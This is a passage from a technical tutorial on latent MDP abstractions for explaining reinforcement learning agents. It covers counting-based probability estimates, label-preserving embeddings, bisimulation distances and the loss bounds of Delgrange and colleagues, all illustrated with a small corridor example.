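Splitting A and B back into cells removes the error in the corridor but leaves no abstraction. Larger problems allow groupings in between, but a finer grouping is not always better. Merging every row of Abel's wide hallway loses nothing that matters. Merging only one row is a finer grouping, but it breaks the Markov property because the merged state no longer records which column the agent will step into when it moves forward. Abel calls such a model wrong but potentially useful.

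The other remedy is to add history to the latent state. Each state of the corridor model then becomes a pair, such as "in B, having come from A". The agent never reaches G on the next step from that pair, but does so with probability 0.82 from "in B, having already been in B". If we treat the start of a run like a return from G, the shortest journey now takes four steps, as it should, and has probability 0.67 under the model, close to the true 0.66. But the agent that always goes right produces five different pairs, counting G as a single state, so the model has as many states as the original corridor.

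Banse, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Data-driven memory-dependent abstractions of dynamical systems*, build models of this kind. They call a sequence "spurious" if it occurs in the model but never in the real system, like the two-step trip from A to G. Their method starts with a memory of one observation, adds one at a time, and stops when a longer memory hardly changes the set of possible sequences. For a class of deterministic systems, they prove that the model comes to behave like the real system with a small disturbance, which shrinks to zero as the memory grows. The proof assumes the transition probabilities are known exactly, and some systems would need an infinite memory for a perfect match.

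Agents themselves often need the same remedy when they can't observe the full state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists two common forms: stacking recent observations, and adding the hidden state of a recurrent network, a neural network that carries a summary of the past. Stacking is better for explanation because a person can read "in B, having come from A", while a hidden state is another list of numbers to interpret.

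### Estimating the probabilities by counting

The formulas for P̄ and R̄ require the original probabilities, which are usually unknown. Recorded runs of the agent are enough to estimate them. One replaces each original state in the record with its latent state and computes

P̄(s̄′ | s̄, a) ≈ N(s̄, a, s̄′) / N(s̄, a),

where N(s̄, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in s̄, and N(s̄, a, s̄′) is the number of those times it arrived in s̄′. If the record contains 1,000 uses of "right" in A and 450 of them end in B, the estimate is 0.45. The average reward over the same 1,000 steps estimates R̄(A, right).

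The counts determine the weights, so nobody has to choose them. Starre and colleagues show in their analysis that each original state receives a weight equal to its share of the recorded uses of that action in the group. In their survey, they name two cases in which the counts converge to an accurate model: when the policy is fixed, and when the grouping is a bisimulation. A trained agent that no longer learns has a fixed policy. While an agent is still learning, how often it visits each state changes, so the counts mix several sets of weights.

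Explanation methods use the same arithmetic, often without separating the actions. In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each recorded transition from a group of n adds 1/n to the probability of the edge it follows. In *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and Richards count moves between abstract states and divide each row of counts by its total. They expect the result to give insight only if the reader remembers that it is a compressed model estimated from limited data.

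Grouping states affects how much data is enough, because standard error bounds assume independent samples and samples from a merged state may not be independent. Starre and colleagues give an example in which latent state A contains states 1 and 2. State 1 leads to B with probability 0.6, state 2 leads to B with probability 0.4, and both otherwise lead to C. B always returns the agent to state 1, and C always returns it to state 2. If the agent starts in state 1, its second departure from A leads to B with probability 0.52 overall, but with probability 0.6 if its first departure also led to B.

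They prove a bound that survives this dependence. After N uses of an action in a latent state, the counted probabilities differ from the weighted averages by more than ε in total with probability at most

2^|S̄| × exp(−Nε² / 8),

where |S̄| is the number of latent states. For the three-state corridor, a total error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 4,060 uses of each action in each latent state. With independent samples, the standard bound would ask for about 960. For a model with 512 latent states, the size that Delgrange and colleagues used for CartPole, the figure rises to about 286,000. That is probably far too pessimistic, since most latent states lead to only a few others. The bound also covers sampling error alone. More data brings the estimate of P̄(B | A, right) closer to 0.45, and the impossible two-step journey stays in the model. The local losses, introduced with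 bisimulation below, measure the error that comes from the grouping itself.

Recordings of one agent can sometimes be used to model another. Chaudhari and colleagues multiply each count by an importance weight, the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the agent's actions up to that point. With the best settings, their estimates of a policy's total reward had lower error than those of existing methods in all twelve cases they tried. These estimates used only 32 abstract states for CartPole and 16 for a sepsis treatment simulator with 747 states. The method works only if the recorded agent has some chance of taking every action that the other agent would take.

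The corridor agent fails this requirement because it never goes left. N(A, left) and N(B, left) are therefore zero, and the formula for P̄ divides zero by zero. Estimating those rows requires running a different policy in the corridor. The neural transition models that Delgrange and colleagues train instead of using a table of counts will still produce probabilities for "left", but here they would have no observations of that action to learn from.

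## The labelling function

A reader of the corridor model knows what A and B mean because φ lists their cells. When φ is a neural network, a latent state is only a string of bits, such as one of the 8,192 strings of length 13 in the pendulum model. A table of probabilities between such strings explains little to a person. The labelling function ℓ connects the strings to words through the atomic propositions. The user also needs these labels to ask precise questions, since "How likely is the agent to reach the goal?" is precise only if some states have the label "goal".

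### Label preservation

A latent state can have a label only if all its original states agree on it. If φ merged cell 4 of the corridor with the goal, "the agent is at the goal" would be neither true nor false in the merged state. Delgrange and colleagues therefore require φ to preserve labels:

if φ(s) = s̄, then ℓ(s) = ℓ̄(s̄).

The embedding φ never maps two states with different labels to the same latent state. To guarantee this, the method reserves one bit of each latent state for each proposition and copies ℓ(s) into those bits. The neural network produces only the remaining bits. The latent labelling function ℓ̄ reads the reserved bits, so ℓ̄(φ(s)) always equals ℓ(s).

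In the corridor, two bits are enough, one for the goal proposition and one learned bit. A is 00, B is 01 and G is 10. A and B have the same labels, so only the learned bit distinguishes them.

Every reserved bit leaves fewer bits for the network or makes the model larger. The next table shows how Delgrange and colleagues divided the bits in their 2023 models, which have one extra proposition, "reset", for the end of an episode.

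| Task | Total bits | Label bits | Learned bits | Latent states for each set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9 | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| MountainCar | 10 | 4 | 6 | 64 |
| Acrobot | 13 | 8 | 5 | 32 |
| LunarLander | 14 | 7 | 7 | 128 |
| Pendulum | 13 | 5 | 8 | 256 |

Some label strings go unused because some combinations of labels are impossible. In MountainCar, a car at the target is always on the right-hand side of the mountain, so no state has the label "at the target" without "right-hand side".

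A latent policy also receives the copied bits as part of its input, so running it in the original environment requires computing ℓ at every step. A wrong label can therefore change the action as well as the description.

### Labels for five control tasks

The appendix to the 2021 paper by Delgrange and colleagues gives the labels for all five tasks:

| Task | Propositions |
|---|---|
| CartPole | safe cart position (below 1.5); safe pole angle (below 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees) |
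| MountainCar | at the target (position at least 0.5); on the right-hand side of the mountain (position at least −0.5); going forward (velocity at least 0) |
| Acrobot | at the target; for each of the two joints, two propositions that locate its angle and one for its direction of rotation |
| Pendulum | safe angle (within 60 degrees of upright); two propositions that locate the angle; one for the direction of rotation |
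| LunarLander | unsafe angle; leg touching the ground; lands too rapidly; leaning left; leaning right; motors shut down |

Some of these propositions describe success or danger, while others only divide the state space into halves. Six of Acrobot's seven propositions are the signs of the six numbers in its state.

A label's name can imply more than its definition tests, so the name alone is not a reliable guide. Both CartPole tests have only an upper limit, so a pole leaning 0.2 radians counts as unsafe in one direction but safe in the other. The table may lack absolute-value signs, but the 2023 version has the same one-sided tests. That version also puts the MountainCar target beyond 1.5 instead of at 0.5, which is presumably a misprint, since the track ends at 0.6. None of LunarLander's eight state variables describes the motors, so the "motors shut down" label must come from other information.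 The only explanation in the appendix is that the LunarLander labels are based on a heuristic function in the simulator's code.

### Events to ask about

With labels in place, a user can ask about events, which are sets of trajectories. Let C and T be sets of propositions, and say that a state is in T if at least one proposition in T is true there. Delgrange and colleagues use two basic events:

- **Reachability**, written ◇T: the agent is in T at some step.
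- **Constrained reachability**, written C U T and read "C until T": the agent is in T at some step i, and in C at every step before i.

For the lunar lander, ◇{leg touching the ground} expresses the question "Does the lander ever touch down?" Replacing C with "not at an unsafe angle" gives the constrained question "Does it touch down without tilting dangerously first?" The constraint applies only until touchdown, so a lander that touches down upright and then topples over still satisfies the property.

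When a task repeats forever, "ever" is too weak. The corridor agent reaches the goal with probability 1, and so does the agent that flips a coin at every step. One remedy is to discount the event, so that reaching T after t steps counts as γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the agent that always goes right scores 0.63 from cell 1 and the coin-flipping agent scores 0.22. The other remedy is the "reset" proposition, which lets a question stop at the end of an episode. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues used it to ask about failures:

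| Task | Event | Question |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | not reset until unsafe | Does the cart or pole become unsafe before the episode ends? |
| MountainCar, Acrobot | not goal until reset | Does the episode end before the agent reaches its goal? |
| LunarLander | not safe landing until reset | Does the episode end without a safe landing? |
| Pendulum | at some point, not safe, with reset next | Does the episode end with the pendulum outside the safe region? |

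A user can turn such questions into requirements. In the slides *Distillation of RL Policies through Bisimilar Latent Models with Formal Guarantees*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez give as examples a fall probability of at most 0.1 and a success probability of at least 0.9. The probabilities they computed for the five tasks appear later, with the other findings about trained agents.

The definitions of these events matter as much as those of the labels. "Safe landing" means that a leg is touching the ground and the motors are off. The definition doesn't use the labels "unsafe angle" and "lands too rapidly", so a fast and crooked touchdown with the motors off would count as safe.

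Answering questions about a longer sequence of events, such as "Does the agent fetch the key, then open the door, then leave?", requires some memory of what has already happened. The standard method pairs each latent state with the state of a small automaton that tracks progress. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) uses the same construction for rewards. Its automaton, called a reward machine, reads the labels at each step and outputs a reward accordingly. The reward can depend on the past, but the pairs of environment state and automaton state form an ordinary MDP.

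### A "near goal" label in the corridor

Suppose a user wants to know when the agent is about to finish, and labels cell 4 "near goal". Cells 3 and 4 now have different labels, so B has to split. The new model has four latent states: A, cell 3, cell 4 and G. A label for "past halfway", true in both cells 3 and 4, would have left the grouping unchanged.

The split makes the model more accurate. From A, "right" still leads to cell 3 with probability 0.45, but the steps from cell 3 to cell 4 and from cell 4 to G now have their true probability of 0.9. The model also no longer allows the impossible two-step journey from A to G.

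This improvement needs a third bit, because there are now two label bits and one learned bit. If the model is limited to two bits, both are used for labels, leaving no bit for the network to learn. Cells 1, 2 and 3 then merge into one state, since neither proposition is true in any of them. The table compares the chance of reaching the goal within a given number of steps.

| Model | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
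|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| A, B, G (two bits) | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| A, cell 3, cell 4, G (three bits) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Cells 1–3, cell 4, G (two bits) | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

With two bits, adding the label makes the impossible early arrivals more common. This is why Delgrange and colleagues note that the latent space may have to be finer to check some properties.

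With the new label, even the coarsest model gives the correct probability, zero, of reaching the goal without first being "near goal". But label preservation guarantees only that each state's labels are correct, and the timing of the journey still depends on P̄.

### The limits of a written vocabulary

Delgrange and colleagues assume that ℓ is known, meaning that someone has written a program that computes the labels of any state. The user can ask only about what that person thought to name. CartPole has no proposition about speed, so the model has no event for the question "Does the agent keep the cart nearly still?" The learned bits may well encode speed, but they have no names. The 2021 method partly remedies this by also training a decoder that describes the typical original state behind each latent state. A reader could use the decoder to look up the cart's typical speed, one latent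 state at a time.

Adding a proposition after training is difficult because φ may already have merged states where the proposition is true with states where it is false. In the model with A, B and G, for example, we can say only that the agent is near the goal half the time when it is in B.

A word missing from the vocabulary can hide a serious failure. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) describes an agent that carries a package across a bridge, where people may be standing in the way or may have fallen into the river. The propositions "person on the bridge" and "person in the water" lead, respectively, to the duties not to push anyone off and to rescue anyone who is drowning. If the vocabulary contained only the first proposition, a run in which the agent ignored a drowning person could have the same labels as a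 harmless delivery.

Label preservation does not rule this out, since every φ preserves labels when there are no propositions. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the labels seen so far to determine the reward and the end of the task. This is a sensible minimum for learning a task but too low for explaining an agent. For example, the corridor's single goal proposition determines every reward but can't express "near goal".

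*Bridging the Gap* (2020) deals with the problem more directly. Its method explains an agent's decisions using concepts supplied by the user, with classifiers that recognise each concept in a state. While searching for an explanation, the method can detect when these concepts are not enough to produce one. One could then ask the user for more concepts, although some may be irrelevant, or use the agent's internal model to suggest what is missing. Delgrange and colleagues offer no comparable way to detect missing concepts, perhaps because their user starts with a property to check instead of a decision to explain.

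### Names attached to clusters afterwards

Another approach is to group the states first and describe them afterwards. *CODEX* (2023) clusters language tags from an agent's episodes and extracts topic words for each cluster. In one episode of the strategy game StarCraft II, it reduced 530 tags to 12 clusters. Lowering the minimum cluster size from 20 to 10 gave more clusters and a longer, more detailed summary, so the descriptions depend partly on a setting unrelated to the agent. The researchers judged by eye whether the summaries were concise and informative, which is weak evidence that other people would understand them.

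*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) starts from hand-written predicates, which are much like atomic propositions, and clusters states by the predicates' values. For each cluster, it keeps adding the most common combinations of values until they cover a chosen share of the states. The description consists of the predicates that have the same value in all the combinations kept. If the chosen share is 90%, the description can be false for up to 10% of the states in the cluster. Reserved bits allow no such exceptions, but they require one bit for every proposition, useful or not.

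The best evidence that named groups help people comes from *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022), which summarises a policy as a graph of state clusters with plain-language descriptions. Users interpreted the agents' policies accurately 80% of the time with this graph and 10% of the time with the next best method. The comparison tested the graph as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the descriptions. Delgrange and colleagues did not test their labels with users.

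### Labels learned from data

When states are images, a person may be able to recognise "the agent has the key" without being able to write a program that does. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) instead learns the mapping from states to symbols. Much of the work on this problem starts with a rule written in symbols and raw data labelled only with the rule's outcome, such as whether a run satisfied it. The network has to learn which states each symbol refers to. Nobody has to label individual states, but a person still has to choose the symbols and write the rule. The outcomes may also not be enough to determine what each symbol refers to. If a rule treats "red door" and "blue door" alike, for example, no amount of such data can show which symbol refers to which door.

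Learned labels are also sometimes wrong, whereas the usual definition assumes a perfect labelling function. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses this problem for reward machines. Even rare errors would matter for a latent MDP, because a reachability event needs the label to appear only once. Suppose an agent is never unsafe, but at each step a classifier has an independent 1% chance of wrongly labelling the state "unsafe". Over an episode of 200 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The reserved bits would carry these errors into the latent states, so a correct calculation on the latent MDP would give a safe agent a high probability of failure.

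## Bisimulation and the bounds on how far a latent MDP can be wrong

A latent model can preserve labels and still contain errors, such as the corridor model's impossible two-step journey from A to G. Measuring such errors requires a standard for when two states behave alike. Delgrange and colleagues use bisimulation, an exact form of equivalence, and a distance that measures how far two states are from being bisimilar.

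### When two states behave alike

A bisimulation sorts all the states of an MDP into classes. Any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same class must meet three conditions:

1. They have the same labels: ℓ(s₁) = ℓ(s₂).
2. They earn the same reward for every action a: R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a).
3. They have the same chance of moving into each class T under every action: P(T | s₁, a) = P(T | s₂, a).

The third condition requires the two states to lead to equivalent next states, not necessarily the same ones. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from the Atari game Asteroids, where the colours of the rocks vary at random. Two screens that differ only in colour lead to later screens that also differ only in colour.

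Putting every state in a class of its own always meets the conditions, so the useful bisimulation is the one with the fewest classes. Two states are bisimilar if this coarsest bisimulation puts them in the same class.

We can find the coarsest bisimulation for the corridor by starting with large classes and splitting them until nothing violates the conditions. Labels and rewards separate G from the four numbered cells. Cell 4 must then be split from the other three, because "right" leads from it to G with probability 0.9 and never leads there from the others. Cell 3 must be split off next, because it is the only remaining cell that can reach cell 4's class in one step. Cells 1 and 2 must also be separated, because "right" leads to cell 3 with probability 0.9 from cell 2 but never from cell 1. No two cells in the corridor are therefore bisimilar, including the two that make up A.

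Bisimilar states have the same optimal action-values, so merging them loses nothing that matters for planning. But any difference in rewards or transition probabilities between groups of bisimilar states, however small, stops two states from being bisimilar. In Abel's wide hallway, all the cells in a row are bisimilar. If one cell became slightly more slippery, so that a step succeeded 89.9% of the time instead of 90%, it would no longer be bisimilar to its neighbours. The test doesn't distinguish this small difference from the much larger one between a cell and the exit.

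### From a yes-or-no test to a distance

Bisimulation began in computer science as a way to compare programs and other systems that move between states. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first published in 2005) traces it to work by Milner and Park around 1980 on systems without probabilities. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems about a decade later. Starting in 1999, Desharnais and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of whether two states are equivalent with a distance between them. In 2003, Givan, Dean and Greig applied bisimulation to MDPs as a way to merge states. Ferns and colleagues adapted such distances first to finite MDPs and then to infinite ones, including those with continuous states.

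The distance depends on how far apart two probability distributions are. The Wasserstein distance W measures this as the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where d(x, y) is the distance from state x to state y. If d(x, y) is 1 for every pair of different states, W equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

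Delgrange and colleagues fix a policy π and define two versions of the bisimulation distance. One compares labels and the other compares rewards:

- Label distance: d(s₁, s₂) = 1 if the labels differ, and otherwise γ W_d(P_π(· | s₁), P_π(· | s₂)).
- Reward distance: d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − γ) |R_π(s₁) − R_π(s₂)| + γ W_d(P_π(· | s₁), P_π(· | s₂)).

Here R_π is the expected reward under the policy. In both versions, d appears on both sides of the equation because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their successors. Each equation has only one solution, called the fixed point, which one can find by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The resulting distance between two states is zero exactly when they are bisimilar under the policy.

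For the agent that always goes right, with γ = 0.9, the first round gives a label distance of 1 between G and every numbered cell. In the second round, the distance between cells 3 and 4 becomes 0.81, because 0.9 of cell 4's probability goes to G, which is a distance of 1 away, and multiplying by γ gives 0.9 × 0.9. Later rounds spread the differences to earlier cells, and the distances settle at 0.66 between cells 2 and 3 and 0.55 between cells 1 and 2.

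The label distance between these two neighbouring cells is as large as 0.55 because it is the biggest difference over a family of discounted properties, some of which depend on exact timing. For example, the probability of being at the goal after exactly three steps is 0.73 from cell 2 and zero from cell 1. After discounting, the difference is 0.53, almost the entire distance. The discounted probabilities of ever reaching the goal are 0.71 and 0.63, a difference of only 0.08.

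The same definition can compare states from two different MDPs if we pool their states. It then gives the distance between cell 1 and the latent state A that represents it. However, we cannot calculate these distances directly in a continuous environment with unknown dynamics.

### The local losses

DeepMDP provided a way around this problem. Gelada and colleagues wanted a compact representation of the state that would help an agent learn, and they trained it to predict the reward and the next latent state. They then proved that small prediction errors limit how wrong the latent model can be. Their global losses are the largest of these errors over all states and actions, while their local losses are averages over the states and actions that a policy visits. One can estimate the local losses from recorded runs.

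Delgrange and colleagues use the local losses

L_R = E |R(s, ā) − R̄(φ(s), ā)|,

L_P = E d_TV( φP(· | s, ā), P̄(· | φ(s), ā) ).

E is the average over the states that the latent policy visits and the latent actions it takes in the original environment, weighted by the policy's stationary distribution. φP is the distribution of the next latent state when the agent acts in the original environment, d_TV is the total variation distance, and ψ converts each latent action ā into an original action for the environment.

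The corridor model has no reward loss. The next table gives its transition errors for the agent that always goes right.

| Cell | True chance of moving to the next latent state | Chance in the latent MDP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent spends 81.6% of its time in the numbered cells, so L_P = 0.816 × 0.45 = 0.367.

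The rows for "left" do not affect this number, because the agent never goes left. Filling them with random probabilities would leave both local losses unchanged. A small local loss is therefore no evidence that the model is correct about actions the agent doesn't take. The global losses do cover those actions, but measuring them would require data from every part of the environment.

### The bounds and their assumptions

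Gelada and colleagues bounded the error in values using either kind of loss, but they bounded the bisimulation distance only with the global losses. They speculated that a local version should exist. Delgrange and colleagues proved one for latent MDPs with finitely many states, and added labels, events and action embeddings. Their bound on the average label distance between a state and its latent state is

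E d(s, φ(s)) ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ).

Let D be the average distance on the left side of the bound. The proof compares the original and latent models after one step, when they can disagree for two reasons. The latent MDP may give the wrong probabilities for the next latent state, which adds at most L_P on average. The next original state also differs from its own latent state, by an average distance of D again, because the agent's visits follow the stationary distribution. The discount applies to both parts, so D ≤ γ(L_P + D), which rearranges to the bound.

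The bound for the reward distance also includes the reward loss:

E d(s, φ(s)) ≤ L_R + γ L_P K_R / (1 − γK_P).

Under the policy, K_R is the largest difference in reward between any two latent states, and K_P is the largest total variation distance between their next-state distributions. When K_P is small, every latent state has nearly the same next-state distribution, so early errors matter less later. In the corridor, K_P is 1, the maximum, because B and G have no next state in common.

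For values and events, Delgrange and colleagues prove

E |Q(s, ā) − Q̄(φ(s), ā)| ≤ (L_R + γ K_V L_P) / (1 − γ),

E |Q^φ(s, ā) − Q̄^φ(φ(s), ā)| ≤ γ L_P / (1 − γ).

Q and Q̄ are the latent policy's action-values in the original environment and in the latent MDP. In the second line, the superscript φ denotes an event such as "C until T", not the state embedding, and Q^φ is the discounted probability of that event. K_V is the smaller of K_R / (1 − γK_P) and the ratio of the largest absolute latent reward to 1 − γ.

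All these results rest on three assumptions.

- **Ergodicity.** Under every policy, the agent keeps returning to every state, and its visits settle into one stationary distribution. The corridor breaks this rule, because an agent that always goes left never leaves cell 1. The agent that always goes right does visit every state, though, and the proof uses only the stationary distribution of the policy in question. Delgrange and colleagues note that tasks with episodes qualify because each episode restarts. Without this assumption, the guarantees cover only a set of states that the agent never leaves once it has entered.
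- **Bounded rewards.** The rewards lie between −½ and ½ after rescaling. For the corridor this means subtracting 0.5 from each reward, which shifts all values equally.
- **Preserved labels.** A state and its latent state have the same labels, which the reserved bits guarantee. Without this, the label distance between them could be 1 from the start.

The event bound applies only to discounted probabilities. As γ approaches 1, a discounted probability approaches the ordinary one, but the factor γ/(1 − γ) in the bound grows without limit. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for an undiscounted claim such as "the lander crashes in 2% of episodes".

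### The corridor at a discount of 0.9

The corridor is small enough that we can compare the bounds with the actual errors. The table uses the three-state model and the agent that always goes right.

| Quantity | Bound | Actual | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label distance between a state and its latent state | 3.3 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Average error in the discounted probability of reaching the goal | 3.3 | 0.036 | 1 |
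| Average error in value | 16.5 | 0.096 | 10 |

The model predicts goal-reaching well, but the bounds don't guarantee this, because each one is larger than the largest possible error.

Much of the gap comes from errors that cancel. The latent MDP overestimates the chance of leaving A from cell 1 and underestimates it from cell 2 by the same amount. An agent passes through both cells, so its predicted average progress is correct. L_P adds the absolute values of the two errors, and the proof then allows for a new error of full size at every step.

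The label bound is below 1 only if L_P is less than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 0.11 for γ = 0.9 and 0.01 for γ = 0.99. Most of the transition losses that Delgrange and colleagues report are above 0.11. They describe the measured losses themselves as upper bounds on the expected distance, but by their own formula the losses must first be multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99.

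A smaller loss doesn't always mean a better model either. The next table compares three ways of grouping the numbered cells, with G always separate. The last row is the model in which cell 4 has its own "near goal" label.

| Grouping | L_P | Label bound | Actual average error in reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four cells together | 0.276 | 2.48 | 0.086 |
| A and B | 0.367 | 3.31 | 0.036 |
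| A, cell 3, cell 4 | 0.184 | 1.65 | 0.016 |

The extra label halves the loss and cuts the actual error by more than half. Merging all four cells also lowers the loss, because there is less to predict with fewer latent states, but it more than doubles the error. If a model had no labels and every reward were equal, a single latent state would bring both losses to zero. So the losses are more useful for comparing models with the same size and labels than for choosing how coarse a model should be.

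### States that the agent rarely visits

A reader of a latent MDP also needs to know whether the original states inside one latent state resemble each other. For two states with φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), Delgrange and colleagues prove

d(s₁, s₂) ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ) × ( 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂) ),

where d is the label distance and ξ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in s. Similar bounds hold for the reward distance and for values. In their 2023 paper, Delgrange and colleagues call this the quality of the representation, and the average distance between states and latent states the quality of the abstraction.

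The factors 1/ξ appear because the proof starts from D, the average distance between a state and its latent state. A state s that takes up a share ξ(s) of the agent's time contributes ξ(s) × d(s, φ(s)) to this average. That can't exceed D, so d(s, φ(s)) is at most D/ξ(s). The distance from s₁ to s₂ is at most the distance from s₁ to their shared latent state plus the distance from there to s₂, which gives the sum in the formula.

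The agent spends 20.4% of its time in each of cells 1 and 2, so the sum of the reciprocals is 9.8 and the bound is 32.4, while the actual distance between the cells is 0.55. The bound is much looser for rare states. Suppose another model has a transition loss of only 0.001, and two merged states each occur once in 10,000 steps. The sum is then 20,000, and with γ = 0.9 the bound is 0.009 × 20,000 = 180.

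A model could be completely wrong about what follows a state that occurs once in 10,000 steps, and the mistake would add at most 0.0001 to L_P, so the limitation is not just a weakness of the proof. People who want an explanation often ask about such rare states, because they want to understand failures and a well-trained agent rarely fails. One could measure the losses separately on recordings of failures, but the bounds would no longer apply, since the proof needs losses measured under the stationary distribution.

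In a continuous environment, any single state usually has probability zero, so the formula gives no finite bound for two particular states, however often the agent passes near them.

### Estimating the losses from recorded steps

The transition loss compares two distributions, but a recording contains only one next state for each step. Estimating the whole distribution would require returning the environment to the same state and repeating the action many times. Gelada and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by assuming deterministic transitions, for which one next state is enough.

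Delgrange and colleagues allow random transitions and instead estimate an upper bound on the loss. For each recorded step from s to s′, they look up the probability that the latent MDP gave to the latent state that actually came next. The estimate is the average shortfall from 1 over T steps:

L̂_P = (1/T) Σ [ 1 − P̄(φ(s′) | φ(s), ā) ].

The reward estimate L̂_R is the average difference between the recorded and latent rewards. They prove that both estimates are within ε of the quantities they stand for, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

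T ≥ −ln(δ/4) / (2ε²)

steps. For an error of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.005, the values they use in their experiments, this comes to about 33,400 steps. Unlike the bound for a full table of probabilities, this formula doesn't depend on the number of latent states, because there are only two averages to estimate.

An accurate value bound takes far more data, because the bound multiplies any error in the estimated losses. A second theorem of theirs gives the number of steps needed for the whole bound to be accurate to within ε. With K_V = 5, as in the corridor, and the same ε and δ, the theorem gives about 101 million steps.

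The step counts also depend on the questionable simplification that each step is an independent draw from the stationary distribution, which the proof needs in order to use Hoeffding's inequality. But an agent in cell 1 is certain to be in cell 1 or 2 on the next step, so consecutive steps aren't independent. If an episode lasts 200 steps, 33,400 steps cover only 167 episodes, which may be too few to represent how often the agent gets into different situations. Taking steps from many separate runs would be closer to what the proof assumes.

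The estimator also overstates the loss of a perfect model, and more data can't fix this. Suppose the latent MDP is an exact copy of the corridor, with all five states and the correct probabilities, so its true loss is zero. From each numbered cell, the agent moves on with probability 0.9, giving a shortfall of 0.1, and stays put with probability 0.1, giving a shortfall of 0.9. The average shortfall is 0.18 in those cells and 0.147 overall. Multiplying by 9 gives a label bound of 1.3, which is useless as a guarantee.

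The estimator can't separate randomness in the environment from errors in the model, so for the three-state model it gives 0.404 instead of the true 0.367. Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that random latent transitions can leave a residual loss, and they expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in practice.

### Looser and extended forms of equivalence

Exact bisimulation compares states action by action, so it can't merge mirror-image cells such as 3 and 3′ in the folded corridor. Rosas instead compares each action with its closest counterpart in the other state. If the distance between next states also allows this matching, cells 3 and 3′ are at distance zero. Rosas proves that the largest error in estimated optimal values is at most

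(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the abstract problem. The abstraction error measures how much the original states and actions differ from their abstract counterparts. This distinguishes error due to a poor model from error due to an unfinished solution, although the factor 1/(1 − γ) remains in the bound.

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) loosens the requirement differently, by comparing options rather than single steps with the latent MDP. A latent action stands for an option, a small policy that runs until the agent leaves its current region. An abstraction is realizable if, from every state where the agent can enter the region, some option does at least as well as the latent MDP predicts, within a tolerance α for rewards and β for the discounted chance of reaching each neighbouring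 region.

In the corridor, an agent that always goes right enters A only at cell 1 and B only at cell 3. If we lower the probabilities of moving from A to B and from B to G from 0.45 to 0.424, the values of A, B and G exactly match those of cell 1, cell 3 and the goal. Three latent states are enough for correct values, even though no two cells are bisimilar. But the average journey in the model now takes 4.72 steps instead of the true 4.44, and the impossible two-step journey still has probability 0.18. This model is worse than the original three-state one for explaining when things happen.

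Cipollone and colleagues also let a latent transition depend on the previous latent state, as in the earlier "in B, having come from A" pairs. This may not be enough if a region has several entrances. In their example, the exit is 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another. With γ = 0.95, the discounted chances of reaching the exit are 0.57 and 0.34, so no single prediction fits both entrances.

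They prove that every MDP homomorphism is a perfectly realizable abstraction, meaning that both tolerances are zero, and that the reverse is false. For an imperfect abstraction, the latent MDP overestimates the value of the combined options by at most

α / (1 − γ)² + β |S̄| / ((1 − γ)² (1 − γ̄)),

where γ̄ is the latent MDP's own discount factor. With both discounts at 0.9, three latent states, α = 0 and β = 0.01, this is 30, although no value in such a task can exceed 10. The criterion is also about what some policy could achieve. A model that meets it can be useful for planning without describing what a particular trained agent does.

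Longer actions can also allow coarser states under a form of bisimulation. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) defines a bisimulation over skills (another name for options). Two states are equivalent if the same skills are available in both, and each skill has the same expected reward and the same discounted probability of ending in each class. If the corridor agent's only skill is "go right until the goal" and there is no discounting, all four numbered cells are equivalent. With γ = 0.9 they are not, because the skill takes longer from cell 1 than from cell 4.

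Huang and colleagues prove that joining skills end to end never forces the states to become finer and can allow them to become coarser. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, training separate models with skills of different lengths. One model with 20-step skills used at most about 56 bits for each latent state, while one with 5-step skills used about 121. A separate network still predicted the robot's position better from the smaller latent state, explaining 98% of the variation, against 90% from the larger one. For the same number of bits, models with longer skills preserved less information about the joints and their speeds.

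A state that mostly records position would probably be easier for a person to describe, but it would be a poor basis for explaining why the robot fell over, because the longer skills leave out the details of its movement. Huang and colleagues prove that their training method yields a bisimulation if the networks are flexible enough and training reaches the best possible solution. They do not bound the error when training falls short of that solution.

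## Learning a latent MDP with a variational autoencoder

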